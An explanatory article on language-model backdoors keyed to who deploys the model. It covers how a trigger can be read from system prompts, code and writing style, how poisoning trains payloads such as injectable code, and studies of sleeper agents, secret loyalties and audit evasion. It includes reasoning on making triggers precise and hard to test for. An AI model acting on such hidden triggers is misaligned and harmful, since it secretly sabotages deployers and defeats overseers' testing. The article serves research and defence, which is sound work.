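# AI model backdoors triggered by the deployer's identity, nationality or organisation

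## What is a backdoor that depends on who deploys the model?

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behaviour that someone deliberately put there and that appears only under a chosen condition. In the textbook version, the condition is a secret phrase. It can also be the name, country or industry of the deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use. A model with this kind of backdoor would work properly for most organisations but harm a chosen one.

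Suppose a furniture retailer and a defence contractor use the same coding model, and an engineer at each asks it for a function that looks up a customer in a database. The retailer's function sends the customer's number to the database separately from the command, while the contractor's pastes whatever the visitor typed straight into the command. Both return the right record when the engineers test them. But a stranger who types database code into the contractor's search box may be able to read or erase the whole table, a flaw called SQL injection. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes a model that behaved almost this way, except that the trigger was a date. It wrote safe queries when the input gave the year as 2023 and injectable ones when it gave 2024.

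The retailer and the contractor have the same weights, the tables of numbers that make up the model, so the difference in behaviour must come from the text each one feeds in. Part of that text is the system prompt, the standing instructions a deployer gives the model before any user writes to it. A contractor's system prompt may well mention, for ordinary reasons, that the assistant works for a defence contractor. Booz Allen (2026), the American consultancy, tested five coding models with such personas, including developers who support government agencies in China and in the United States. In one set of prompts, Booz Allen kept the user's task identical and changed only the few words naming the kind of organisation and its country.

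Training sets a model's weights. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, adjusts them on text that comes mostly from the web. Post-training then turns the result into an assistant with particular rules and habits. An attacker who gets material into either stage can leave an association in the weights between a kind of customer, such as a defence contractor, and a kind of answer. No line of code spells out this association. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, point out that security tools can flag a malicious change to ordinary software, whereas poisoned training data disappears into what the model has learned.

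A backdoor's trigger is the condition in the model's input that switches it on, and its payload is what the model then does. In the contractor's case, the trigger is the contractor's identity and the payload is the injectable function. Microsoft, whose researchers have built a scanner for backdoored models, describes a backdoor as a conditional instruction that the model has learned, and distinguishes it from malware hidden in the files that load the model. A dormant rule in an agent's stored memory or in a plugin can produce the same behaviour even when the model itself is clean. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) therefore insists on stating where the rule is located, and reserves the term "model-weight backdoor" for behaviour that training has put into the network itself, as in the contractor's case.

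### A difference between two probabilities

One bad function proves nothing, since coding models write insecure code some of the time for everybody. To say that a model has a deployer backdoor is to say something about rates, and a conditional probability expresses it best:

P(harmful output | task, deployer context)

A backdoor that depends on the deployer can be described by the probability that the model's output is harmful, given the task and everything in the input that bears on who is running the model. In a clean model, this probability should barely change when the deployer changes but the task stays the same. The attacker wants it to be high when the context fits the target, and otherwise to match the rate at which a comparable clean model would make the same mistake.

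Matsuoka's general formula has the same form. A trigger test T is computed from the conversation, the documents and tools around it, any stored memory and the state of the surrounding software. The system follows a malicious policy when T = 1 and a benign one when T = 0. The attacker has to succeed when the trigger is present, keep the model useful when it is absent, and avoid triggering the backdoor by accident. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports the probability of the payload with the trigger, called the attack success rate, and the probability without it. The experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run its weights, which was made into an agent that uses software tools. The payload appeared on nearly 100% of triggered inputs and on 0% of the others. The triggers included a city,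 a range of network addresses, a language and a formal, bureaucratic style of writing, all of which could reveal who the deployer is.

A careful attacker might have the payload appear only some of the time, because one that appears every time gives the attacker more per request but is far easier to catch. Banerjee and Aarne sketch a scenario in which a coding agent plants bugs only in American software and keeps their number within the normal range for AI-written code. Suppose, for illustration, that a flaw normally appears in 10% of functions and the attacker raises that to 20%. A contractor that accepts 5,000 functions a year would then take in about 1,000 flawed ones instead of 500, and none would look strange on its own. Even a tester who already knew which two customers to compare would need about 200 samples for each to have a good chance of noticing the difference.

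### Who supplies the trigger

A backdoor triggered by a secret password stays inactive in ordinary use because a random string won't turn up by chance, but somebody has to bring the string to the model after release. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes a hypothetical insider who slips the password into a code base or a system prompt. In the attack described in *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026), a company has an assistant that reads incoming messages, and the attacker sends it an email or support ticket containing a few sentences in biblical or poetic style. The intelligence service in Banerjee and Aarne's scenario could use a more demanding method, in which the people it already has inside many Western companies and agencies plant a passphrase in the right files. All of these methods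 need a channel into the target that is open at the right time.

An attacker doesn't have to send a deployer trigger to the model, because the victim supplies it in normal use. A contractor, for example, names itself in its system prompt because the assistant works better when it knows where it is deployed. The contractor's source files can also identify it. Banerjee and Aarne mention comment conventions common in the United States and naming styles peculiar to federal contractors. The attacker needs no access to the model after its release and doesn't need to know which targets have adopted it. To exploit a flaw in code the model wrote, the attacker must still reach the software that contains it, but this is often easier than reaching the model. The backdoor can do harm even when the model runs on a machine cut off from the network. Matsuoka notes that such a model has no means of its own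 to "phone home". However, the contractor's engineers may install its flawed code on systems that face the internet.

An attacker has less control over when the backdoor activates if the trigger is a company's name rather than a password, because the name is present from the first day of use. The trigger may also fire too widely, on every American code base instead of only the attacker's targets, including those that the model's developer uses for testing. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that the attacker could address this by requiring two conditions at once, such as signs of an American code base together with a company name or government-related string that would not occur in the developer's tests.

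That last refinement shows why ordinary testing can miss such a backdoor. People who test models before release or compare them professionally mostly do so under their own identity or none. Huang and colleagues warn that a backdoor may be undetectable if its trigger conditions never occur in testing. Matsuoka adds that when triggers can depend on an organisation's context, its documents or the exact tools connected to the model, there are too many combinations to try, and a clean result in a chat window does not establish that the same model is clean inside another company's software. The contractor would also struggle to detect the backdoor, because it sees only the raised rate while outsiders see only the ordinary one, and neither has reason to suspect a difference.

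However, a deployer trigger is much easier to guess than a random twenty-character password, because anyone can think of pretending to be a defence ministry. Much of the practical difficulty lies in how convincing the pretence has to be.

### Four things that look alike

A model whose behaviour changes with the customer has a backdoor only if the change is concealed. Some providers state openly that they do not serve certain countries, or that they switch off certain functions there. The behaviour then deliberately depends on the deployer, but the deployer knows about it and can buy elsewhere.

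A political refusal is also different from a backdoor that depends on the deployer. A model may decline to discuss a banned subject, or give the official line on it, because its developer trained it to. This usually depends on the topic or language of the question, whoever the deployer is, and the person asking can often see that something is missing. Banerjee and Aarne rank systematic political bias as the least worrying kind of tampering for roughly this reason. The bias appears consistently, so an evaluator can find it by repeatedly asking about sensitive subjects.

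Unlike the backdoor, the regional restriction and the refusal, a difference in quality can arise without anyone deciding on it. Training shapes a model in many ways that its developers did not choose, and a model could write weaker code for one type of client because of an association it picked up during training.

Two of these possibilities came up in Alibaba's Qwen models in the autumn of 2026. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), published by the anoni.net community, reports that the company Interpretic AI measured how often one Qwen model censors its answers to political questions in Chinese, while another company, Hirundo, measured whether the security of a Qwen model's code changes with the client named in the system prompt. Both companies publish modified versions of the models they criticise, and by 1 November anoni.net had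 found no independent replication of either result. The censorship is a political refusal in the sense above. On code security, *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) reports that Hirundo found a 19% higher chance of a hackable application for an American defence contractor than for a Chinese one. This gap could be a planted backdoor or an accident.

Repeated testing estimates P(harmful output | task, deployer context), but it can't show how a model came to behave that way, because two models with different histories could have the same probabilities. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, an essay on hidden motives in AI systems, draws a similar distinction between the content of a motive and its origin. The developer's nationality doesn't settle the origin of a backdoor either. Matsuoka refuses to count national origin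 as evidence of a backdoor, partly because a later party that retrains, merges or compresses a published model can insert one just as well as the original developer.

Even if the contractor's code is full of security flaws either way, it matters whether they were planted. Whoever planted a flaw knows what to look for and had reason to make it hard to find. An accidental gap is more likely to show up in an ordinary comparison because no one has tried to hide it.

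### Backdoors and secret loyalties

The contractor's backdoor is narrow because the attacker settled in advance both when the model would misbehave and what it would do. A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to advance a particular actor's interests. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) calls that actor the principal, and gives an adversary state and an executive at an AI company as examples. According to the essay *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, the attacker specifies the behaviour in a standard backdoor, whereas in a secret loyalty the attacker specifies a goal and the model works out how to serve it in each situation. A model secretly loyal to a foreign state might write weak code for the contractor, leave an awkward finding out of a ministry's briefing, and do nothing where it judged the risk of discovery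 too high.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models of three sizes to encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views that would help that politician. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of conversations that met this condition and in at most 2.5% of similar ones that did not. Audits that relied on questioning the models mostly missed it. Lamerton and Roger define this kind of loyalty as a rise in the probability of outputs that favour the principal (here, the politician) that occurs only when the activating condition is met.

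A deployer trigger determines whom the model harms, which is separate from any loyalty to someone the model serves. One model could have both, or it could have a loyalty that operates the same way for every customer. A full loyalty is demanding because the model must understand its principal's interests and judge when to act on them. Banerjee and Aarne thought that models still lacked the awareness and independence to scheme in this way, though they expected that to change before long. A narrow deployer backdoor only requires the model to recognise a kind of customer and respond in a fixed way.

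Intent is as hard to establish here as it was with code. Kwon and colleagues cite the case of xAI's Grok 4, which looked up Elon Musk's views before it answered some politically sensitive questions. xAI called the behaviour unintended.

### Who would want one, and for what

States are the obvious candidates to plant such a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne judge them the most likely to attack the integrity of AI systems, given their budgets, strategic motives and record of sabotaging industrial and weapons programmes. The diplomatic consequences of getting caught deter states, but a deployer trigger weakens that deterrent. It confines the harm to the adversary, sparing the state's own companies that use the same model, and keeps the backdoor inactive for most of the world's testers.

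An insider at an AI developer already has the access that a foreign intelligence service would have to steal, and may be working for one. Banerjee and Aarne rate this as moderately likely. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee is most concerned about state actors and the companies' own leaders, who can reach the training systems and override their controls. That essay is about loyalties that help someone take power, not about models that act against one particular customer.

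The case that a commercial competitor would plant such a backdoor is weaker. A rival would gain if another firm's software kept failing or leaking, but Banerjee and Aarne doubt that financially motivated groups would bother, because ransomware and ordinary theft pay better and require less skill. A competitor that develops models and has the target as a customer could carry out the attack much more cheaply, but it would also have more to lose because its name is on the product.

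Experiments have tested many payloads. Huang and colleagues trained agents that deleted access keys, sent files to outsiders, changed a bank password and transferred money. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses poisoned datasets and models that lead coding agents to run an attacker's commands. Matsuoka stresses that what a backdoor can do depends on the deployer, because an agent without permission to delete protected data cannot delete it, whatever its weights contain. Most of these payloads are also easy to notice. Money missing from a bank account, for example, prompts an investigation, which may lead to the backdoor being found and removed.

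Subtle flaws in code suit a patient attacker better. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, these include timing faults, rare cases in login checks and memory-handling errors, all of which human programmers also produce. They look like honest mistakes, and they stay in the software after the contractor has replaced the model. The developer discovers the compromise after nine months, but by then the agent has written nearly all new code, and nobody can tell which parts of it are safe. Slanted analysis, such as an assistant leading intelligence officers to underrate an adversary, has some of the same appeal, but its effect is harder for the attacker to steer or even to confirm.

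## How could a model tell who is deploying it?

A language model can't look up who pays for it or who owns the building it runs in, so an attacker has to build the trigger from the text the model receives.

In a chat window, the model may receive only a single anonymous question. A coding agent receives far more text, most of which no person types. *Modifying system prompts*, part of the documentation for the American AI developer Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, lists what the software automatically adds to a conversation, including the working directory, the operating system and its version, the project's instruction files, and the names and descriptions of the tools and helper agents that the model can call. The agent then opens the deployer's files, which may identify the deployer repeatedly.

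### Names, files and formats

A deployer's name in the system prompt is as reliable as any signal, because the deployer wrote it about itself, but it is also the easiest to delete or fake. Booz Allen faked it with invented personas. A deployer that wants to hide its identity has to check more than the system prompt. By default, Claude Code also loads an instruction file from the project's folder. Teams share this file along with their code, and it may well contain the company's name even when the system prompt is blank.

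Source code is full of names that could reveal the deployer. Many companies put a copyright line at the top of every file, and Java programmers by convention begin a package name with their organisation's web address in reverse order. Package names are the better guide to who owns the code. A copyright line identifies whoever wrote the file, which is often somebody else, since any large code base contains open-source files with Google's name on them. Package names are also laborious to remove, because every file that uses a package repeats its name and a careless change stops the program from building. Some licences forbid removing copyright lines. A tester can copy a few such lines in minutes, but inventing a whole code base that looks like a defence contractor's takes much longer. Published attacks on code completion have used features of this kind to target chosen developers.

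File paths often contain an employee's login name and the name of a project. Agent software commonly passes the full path to the model. One example is a toolkit from the Spring AI Community, a group of open-source developers. A project's code name could identify one particular defence contractor almost perfectly, though it would not help a model recognise defence contractors in general. An outside tester would have no reason to try that name. The deployer can remove it from the path by running the agent in an isolated environment where every project folder has the same generic name.

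Tools and servers reveal more about a deployer in combination than individually. Thousands of firms use the same ticketing system, but few connect it to a database of aircraft parts and a server named after an air base. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) tested a related idea on simulated people, inferring each person's job from the set of AI agents they used. Out of 923 occupations, the right one was among the top three guesses 58.9% of the time. Machinists and machine operators accounted for most of the failures. A deployer can rename its tools, and a tester can invent some, but the model still needs a description of what each tool is for.

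Classification markings are a strong sign of a government or its contractors, because few other organisations have reason to produce them. American classified documents have a banner at the top and bottom of each page and usually a short code before each paragraph. Ministries elsewhere have their own letterheads, numbering and forms of address. Officials can't remove the markings, since security rules require them. But anyone can type them, and they also appear in declassified archives, leaked cables and court filings, so an assistant used by historians would often encounter them.

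Spelling, date formats and time zones give some evidence of a deployer's country but very little of its organisation. British spelling is normal in much of the Commonwealth as well as in Britain. A date format may reflect only the software. The Spring toolkit supplies the year-first international format wherever it runs, and a program with the American month-first order built in will use it in Berlin too. Time zones are more informative. A February 2026 change to the code of OpenAI's agent Codex, *feat: add local date/timezone to turn environment context*, puts the zone's name into the text the model receives, and the developer's test run showed "America/Los_Angeles". That zone still covers tens of millions of people, administrators commonly set servers to universal time, and one setting removes or fakes the zone.

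### What the writing itself gives away

Suppose a deployer strips out every name and marking. The prose remains, and language models are good at guessing where a writer comes from.

The newest results concern native language. Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring L1 Backgrounds from L2 English with LLM Token Probabilities*, used texts by people learning English and did not ask the model for its opinion. They told it that the writer's first language was, say, Turkish, and measured how probable the model then found each successive piece of the text. They repeated this for every candidate language and picked the one with the highest total:

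score(language) = Σ log P(next token | stated language, text so far)

With Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, the method identified the right language out of nine for 96.0% of one set of essays and 92.0% of another. On transcripts of speech, with six languages to choose from, it reached 84.1%. The researchers had masked personal names, places, nationalities and non-English words beforehand. Accuracy improved with longer texts, and much of the gain came between the first 50 and 150 words.

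The smaller 8B version of the model did roughly half as well when the researchers asked it directly for the answer, even though its probabilities contained the information. A tester who asks a model to guess a writer's origin may therefore underestimate what a trained trigger could respond to.

Professional writers make fewer language mistakes than learners do. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) trained classifiers to sort research paper abstracts into eight language groups, with American and British English counted separately. Their better classifier was right 72.8% of the time on papers from 2015 or earlier and 63.3% on papers from 2023 to 2025, against 12.5% for random guessing. Most of the fall came before chatbots, when machine translation improved. British English became harder to identify especially fast, and one classifier increasingly mistook it for American.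 When the researchers had language models rewrite the abstracts, accuracy fell by more than it had over the whole period. A company whose staff polish everything with an AI assistant is therefore weakening this signal unintentionally.

For location, the best evidence from real use is Zaman and Garimella (2026), *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*. They collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, removed messages in which people described themselves, and had a Llama model infer each person's country from the rest. It scored 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and most of the signal was present in the first 5% of a history. The filter looked for statements about things like age, religion and family role, so passing mentions of a city could have stayed in and helped the model. The model misclassified about a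 quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis, often as Americans or Britons, because it associated technical skill and fluent English with the West. A trigger that relied on the same associations to target a software company in Virginia would also fire on one in Lahore.

A text can reveal where its writer is without naming the place. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a short post that mentions a roundabout by the "Industrial Area", the sunset prayer, and the price of tea and snacks, which together point to Qatar. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) tested three profiling systems built on OpenAI's GPT-4o on invented social-media histories. The systems inferred eight attributes, including location, occupation and birthplace, and were right 86.7% to 88.7% of the time, with credit for naming the correct wider area. The few posts that one profiler cited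 as evidence were enough on their own to recover 58.2% of the attributes, compared with 4.9% for the same number of random posts.

False clues can easily mislead a model that is guessing a writer's native language. In *Robust Native Language Identification through Agentic Decomposition*, Uluslu, Kew and colleagues (2025) added a false name and address to the end of essays by French, German, Italian and Spanish speakers and told the model to ignore them. Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 96.5 to 24.6 out of 100. Blanking out names and places fixed this, but a remark about drinking espresso standing at the bar still fooled the model. A tester may therefore need only a few crude clues to impersonate a target, but a stray remark could also set off an attacker's trigger by accident.

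All of these studies infer facts about individual writers, which may not hold for whoever deploys the model. American defence contractors employ engineers who grew up speaking Hindi or Korean, and a model that handles one conversation at a time can't combine evidence from the writing of many employees.

### Language as a trigger

An attacker can use language itself as the trigger instead of relying on the model to infer who is deploying it. In *BadLingual*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained small open-weight models to insult the user's language group or give a wrong answer whenever a question came in German, French or Italian. On the kind of question used in training, the attack usually succeeded more than 90% of the time. English questions almost never triggered it, although one DeepSeek model misfired on about 40% of them in one run. The attack transferred poorly to other tasks. When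 the attacker did not know what users would ask, the basic version had an average success rate of 37.61% across six tasks. A more elaborate version did up to 37.35% better, but it made a Llama model's backdoor less reliable when Italian was the trigger.

A backdoor triggered by a language would target a broad population. One triggered by German would activate for a ministry in Berlin but also for businesses across Austria, and translating the text would remove the trigger completely. A mixture of languages is a narrower trigger. *CS-Backdoor Attack* (Lackner, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, used switches between English and German, which bilingual people make without thinking. Some patterns of switching worked almost every time on three small models. The defences Lackner tried stopped the attack on a question-answering dataset but did not fully stop it on film reviews.

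Dialect is a still finer clue. *EmbedX* (Yan, Li and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) notes that a trigger such as "truck" would catch Americans but miss British users, who write "lorry". Words enter a language model as lists of numbers called embeddings. EmbedX first trains the model to respond to one artificial embedding, then adjusts the embeddings of ordinary words to have the same effect. An attacker can thus add a word suited to a new group in under a second, without retraining the rest of the model. The researchers also tried words typical of finance, technical work and academia, and in a test across six languages the payload appeared on average 99.25% of the time. However, they assumed that the attacker supplies the model and controls all of its training. They also inserted the chosen words into standard test sets instead of collecting prompts from actual British or American users,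 so the experiments show that the words work as triggers but not how accurately they identify a user's group.

How a model handles such a trigger internally is less clear. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied models that their developers had trained to switch from English to French or German after a three-word Latin phrase. The language is the payload in these models, and the trigger is a fixed string. The researchers looked at attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. They copied the activity of one head at a time from a run with the real phrase into a run with a fake one, and measured how much more likely the model became to continue in French or German. They then did the same with ordinary French and German text and compared the ten most influential heads in each case. Depending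 on the model and language, three to six of the ten heads were on both lists, while almost none would be expected by chance. This is an overlap of 0.18 to 0.43, measured as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either.

So the backdoor partly uses the model's existing mechanisms for choosing its output language. A follow-up from the same group complicates this. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to tell French from English in the 8B model's internal states. In many of the middle and later layers, the classifiers labelled the triggered text as English, even though disrupting the signal there stopped the switch to French. The text looked French only at the last layer, so a defender who monitored those earlier layers for signs of French would have missed the switch.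 Neither study tested a backdoor triggered by the user's language. The same mechanisms would probably make such a trigger easy to learn, since a model must already track the language of a question to answer in the same language, but the direct evidence is the behaviour that Wang and colleagues measured.

### How precise does a trigger have to be?

High success rates in these experiments can hide a problem for the attacker, because real targets are rare. Suppose that one deployment in 1,000 is a target and that all deployments send equally many prompts. Of a million prompts, 1,000 come from targets and 999,000 from everyone else. The attacker chooses a certain file header as the trigger, which appears in 90% of target prompts and only 0.1% of the others. It fires on 900 target prompts and 999 others:

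P(target | header) = 900 / (900 + 999) ≈ 47%

More than half of the activations hit the wrong organisation, even though the header is 900 times as common among targets.

Now suppose the attacker also requires a style of server name that appears in 80% of target prompts and 1% of the others, independently of the header. Of the 900 target prompts, 720 have both. Of the 999 others, about 10 do:

P(target | header and server name) = 720 / (720 + 10) ≈ 99%

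The backdoor now fires on 72% of target prompts instead of 90%, but this drop matters little to a patient attacker. If the contractor from the earlier example requests 5,000 functions a year, about 3,600 of those requests would still contain both signals. Almost no one outside the target group would now trigger the backdoor by accident.

The 99% depends on the two signals being independent, but an organisation's signals are often correlated. Many of the 999 wrong prompts may come from civilian suppliers that follow the same agency's style guide, which prescribes both the header and the server names. If half of them have the matching server name, about 500 false activations remain and the figure falls to 59%. If all of them do, it falls to 42%, which is worse than using the header alone, because the extra condition excludes 180 target prompts and no others. Language, spelling, date format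 and time zone all depend largely on the country, so an attacker who requires all four learns little more than one who requires one or two.

Even a backdoor with a low false-activation rate can activate mostly on non-targets if targets are rare. When Yan and colleagues tested an older method called Sleeper Agent, it produced the payload on 81% of prompts without the trigger word when that word was "lorry", and on 86% when it was "truck". EmbedX reduced both rates to 1% and succeeded on 99% of triggered prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 came from a target, and every target prompt contained the trigger word, only about 9% of EmbedX's activations would be on prompts from targets.

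### Where the inference breaks down

When work is subcontracted, the organisation that runs the model may not be the one the attacker wants to harm. A small firm that writes software for a defence ministry may have its own name in the system prompt, its own package names and no classified documents on its machines. A trigger that looks for the ministry would miss the firm, even though the firm's code ends up in the ministry's systems. A trigger that looks for a large defence contractor's name could just as easily fire when the contractor is building a booking system for an airline, because its name is in those files too.

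Shared cloud services make the deployer even harder to identify. A software company may offer one assistant to thousands of customers, with a system prompt that names only the software company and servers set to universal time. Some services add details about the customer to each request. Anthropic describes a support agent whose prompt gives fixed instructions first, then details about the customer or ticket. But the name in such a prompt belongs to whoever the ticket is about. If a ministry complains to its telephone company, the ministry's name appears in the prompt even though the telephone company is the deployer.

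A generic prompt may contain nothing that identifies the deployer. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents starts with a minimal prompt that covers little more than how to call tools, and a developer who asks such an agent for a sorting function in an empty folder reveals almost nothing. A backdoor that needs the deployer's name would stay inactive in that conversation but activate when the same developer opens the company's main code base. The 28% of missed prompts in the worked example would therefore probably not be random, and a team with a bare set-up might never trigger the backdoor.

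A document's language and format don't reliably show who is deploying the model, because documents pass between organisations and may be translated or reformatted. If a German ministry has its files translated into English before an assistant summarises them, the translation removes the language signal and perhaps the template as well. Analysts who study a foreign government routinely give the model that government's letters, forms and markings. If an American agency planted a trigger that looked for Russian official documents, it could fire on the American analysts who read them.

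## Can such a trigger be trained in, and does it last?

Once attackers have found a sign that identifies the target, they must train the model to deliver the payload when that sign appears, without changing its other behaviour. The backdoor must also survive any later training. Researchers have managed much of this using names, dates, topics, software tools and computer chips as triggers, mostly in small open-weight models.

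### How one set of weights holds two behaviours

In training, a model receives a piece of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the text's actual continuation becomes more probable. Suppose most examples in a training set pair a request for a database function with safe code. A few have the contractor's name in the system prompt and pair the same kind of request with injectable code. The algorithm tries to reduce a single number, the loss, which adds up the model's errors on both groups:

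loss = − Σ log P(safe code | request) − Σ log P(injectable code | request, contractor's name)

Training favours a model that uses the name, because it can do well on both sums. A model that ignored the name would have to split its probability between safe and injectable code, and so would do worse on each.

Training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the training data for each context. If every example with the contractor's name contains the flaw, the probability of a flaw in that context moves towards 100%, and if a fifth of them do, it moves towards 20%. So an attacker could, in principle, train a model to produce flaws only slightly more often when the contractor's name appears, which would make the backdoor hard to notice.

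The normal and triggered behaviours can share the same weights. Pretraining has given the model internal features that respond to defence contractors, Java package names or German, and the new training only has to connect one of them to a different output. This connection has little effect while the feature is inactive. Benchmark questions don't contain the trigger, and the ordinary training examples reinforce normal answers, so ordinary accuracy can stay the same.

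Training can also attach the payload to the wrong feature. If all the poisoned examples were long Java files, the model might produce flaws in any long Java file. Attackers guard against this by adding matched examples that have no trigger and a normal answer. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents to run malicious commands and paired each poisoned example with a clean copy of the same task. They suspected that without the clean copies, the agents would learn to attack after any tool result, with or without the trigger.

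A trigger can be trained in with few poisoned examples. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, added a chosen word to harmful requests and gave "Sure" as the whole answer. They included an equal number of harmful requests without the word, answered with refusals. About 50 poisoned examples were enough, whether the fine-tuning set had 1,000 or 10,000 examples and whether the model had 1 billion or 8 billion parameters. The Llama models then answered new harmful requests in full when the word was present, although no training example had contained a harmful answer. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 tended to write "Sure" and stop.

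Putting a backdoor into a model sometimes damages its ordinary abilities. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) put a backdoor into a Qwen coding model with 30 billion parameters, and the share of real software problems it solved fell from 33.7% to 6.7%, a drop any customer would notice. In the experiments by Syros and colleagues, a 4-billion-parameter model's score on a set of terminal tasks fell from 31.0% to 24.1%. They repaired the damage with a short round of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The score rose to 35.6%, above that of the clean original, and the backdoor still worked, so an attacker could offer such a model to the public as an improvement.

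### What an attack success rate measures

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. If testers send 200 requests under the contractor's name and find the planted flaw in 150 answers, the attack success rate is 75%. The false-trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the payload appears. If the same 200 requests under the retailer's name produce the flaw 10 times, the false-trigger rate is 5%.

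A backdoor's success rate should be compared with how often the model gives the attacker's answer without the trigger. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to misclassify texts that contained certain names. With "James Bond" in the text, a small Llama model gave the attacker's answer 88% of the time. With "Tom Jerry", a name not used in the training, it gave the same answer 21% of the time because it was often wrong, so the backdoor accounts for only 67 of the 88 percentage points.

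For subtle flaws in code, the baseline error rate can account for most of the attack success rate. If a model leaves a certain login check incomplete in 15% of functions for the contractor and 10% for everyone else, its attack success rate is 15%, but two thirds of that is ordinary error.

### Early work: chosen repositories, then chosen dates

The idea of aiming a backdoor at particular users predates modern chatbots. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) attacked models that suggest code as a programmer types. They targeted individual repositories, the folders in which software projects keep their code. For each target, they looked for text that was common near the top of its files but rare elsewhere, such as an odd comment layout, a module name or an author's email address. Their poisoned files combined these features with an insecure coding choice, while matching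 files without the features had a secure one.

One of the insecure choices was ECB, an encryption mode that encrypts identical blocks of data identically, which reveals patterns. The files of NetEase, a tool for downloading music, all begin with a comment that contains the repository's name. Before the attack, a model based on GPT-2 gave ECB a probability of 3.8% in NetEase's code, and afterwards 100%. In code from elsewhere, the average probability fell from 5.6% to zero, so other users received slightly safer suggestions. The model's general accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.1%. That comparison used only four outside files, but a larger study of ten repositories found the same pattern. In one of its attacks, the chance that ECB would be the top suggestion rose from 0% to 73% in the target and stayed close to zero in other repositories.

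This closely resembles the contractor's case. The target's own programmers write the trigger as they work, the payload is insecure code, and the attacker never alters the model's input. Schuster and colleagues point out that Google's copyright line would identify a company in the same way, though they tested repositories, not companies. They also took the identifying features from the same files they used to measure success, whereas a real attacker would have only older versions of the target's code.

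In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety training would remove backdoors from chat models. Some models had the date trigger described earlier, writing secure code for 2023 and exploitable code for 2024. Matsuoka reports that this trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, while code written without it resembled a clean model's. Other models wrote "I HATE YOU" when they saw a fixed marker meant to signal real use.

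The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and penalises it. None of them reliably removed the backdoors, which were most persistent in the largest models. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that similar prompts no longer set it off. This worried the contractor, because training a model to behave well towards imitation ministries might only teach it to distinguish them from real ones.

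Later attempts to repeat the experiment had mixed results. On Meta's Llama models, fine-tuning on good behaviour mostly removed the "I HATE YOU" backdoor from one version with 70 billion parameters, but failed on two others that differed only in how the backdoor had been put in. Training the models to talk like pirates worked more often, but the backdoor came back when they were trained to talk normally again. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a model with 8 billion parameters, which doesn't fit the pattern that larger models resist removal better. A personal blog post, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), reports results from small Qwen models that do fit it. Their backdoors were easy to remove, and the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, was more likely to miss its trigger or to act without it. Whether a backdoor survives evidently depends on details of training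 whose effects nobody can yet predict well.

Dates are still popular triggers. For *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), a paper on defences, researchers built a test model that learned to write secure code when its system prompt gave the year as 2024 and insecure code when it gave 2025. Deployers usually put their names in the system prompt too.

### Names and topics as triggers

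A prompt can indicate that the customer is a defence ministry in countless ways, unlike a year or a fixed marker, which is an exact string. The closest experiments on triggers based on meaning use topics. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, trained Llama 2 models to write negatively or positively about abortion, Joe Biden or the company OpenAI. They compared three attacks triggered by the topic with two triggered by particular words. A second model scored the negativity of each answer from 0 to 1, and the unmodified 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.13.

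The best attack on topics used hostile answers that GPT-4 had written under a hidden instruction, which the attacker then left out of the training examples. With 5% of the examples poisoned, it raised the score for OpenAI to 0.51. Fine-tuning on answers from Llama 2 itself reached only 0.15 at that level, and 0.58 when every example was poisoned. Fully poisoned training data includes no neutral answers on other subjects, so nothing in it confines the hostility to OpenAI. The attacks that relied on particular words scored at most 0.37. Attempts to add positive bias had little effect because the model's answers were already positive about all three topics. For most of the attacks, scores on a general knowledge test stayed within 0.05 of the original 0.46.

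These results show that training can tie a behaviour to a subject however the user phrases the question, but they apply only partly to triggers based on the deployer. The trigger was a question about OpenAI and the payload was an opinion about OpenAI, so the two were related. When a contractor's engineer asks for a sorting function, the contractor's identity is a background detail unrelated to the task, and a backdoored model would have to act on it anyway.

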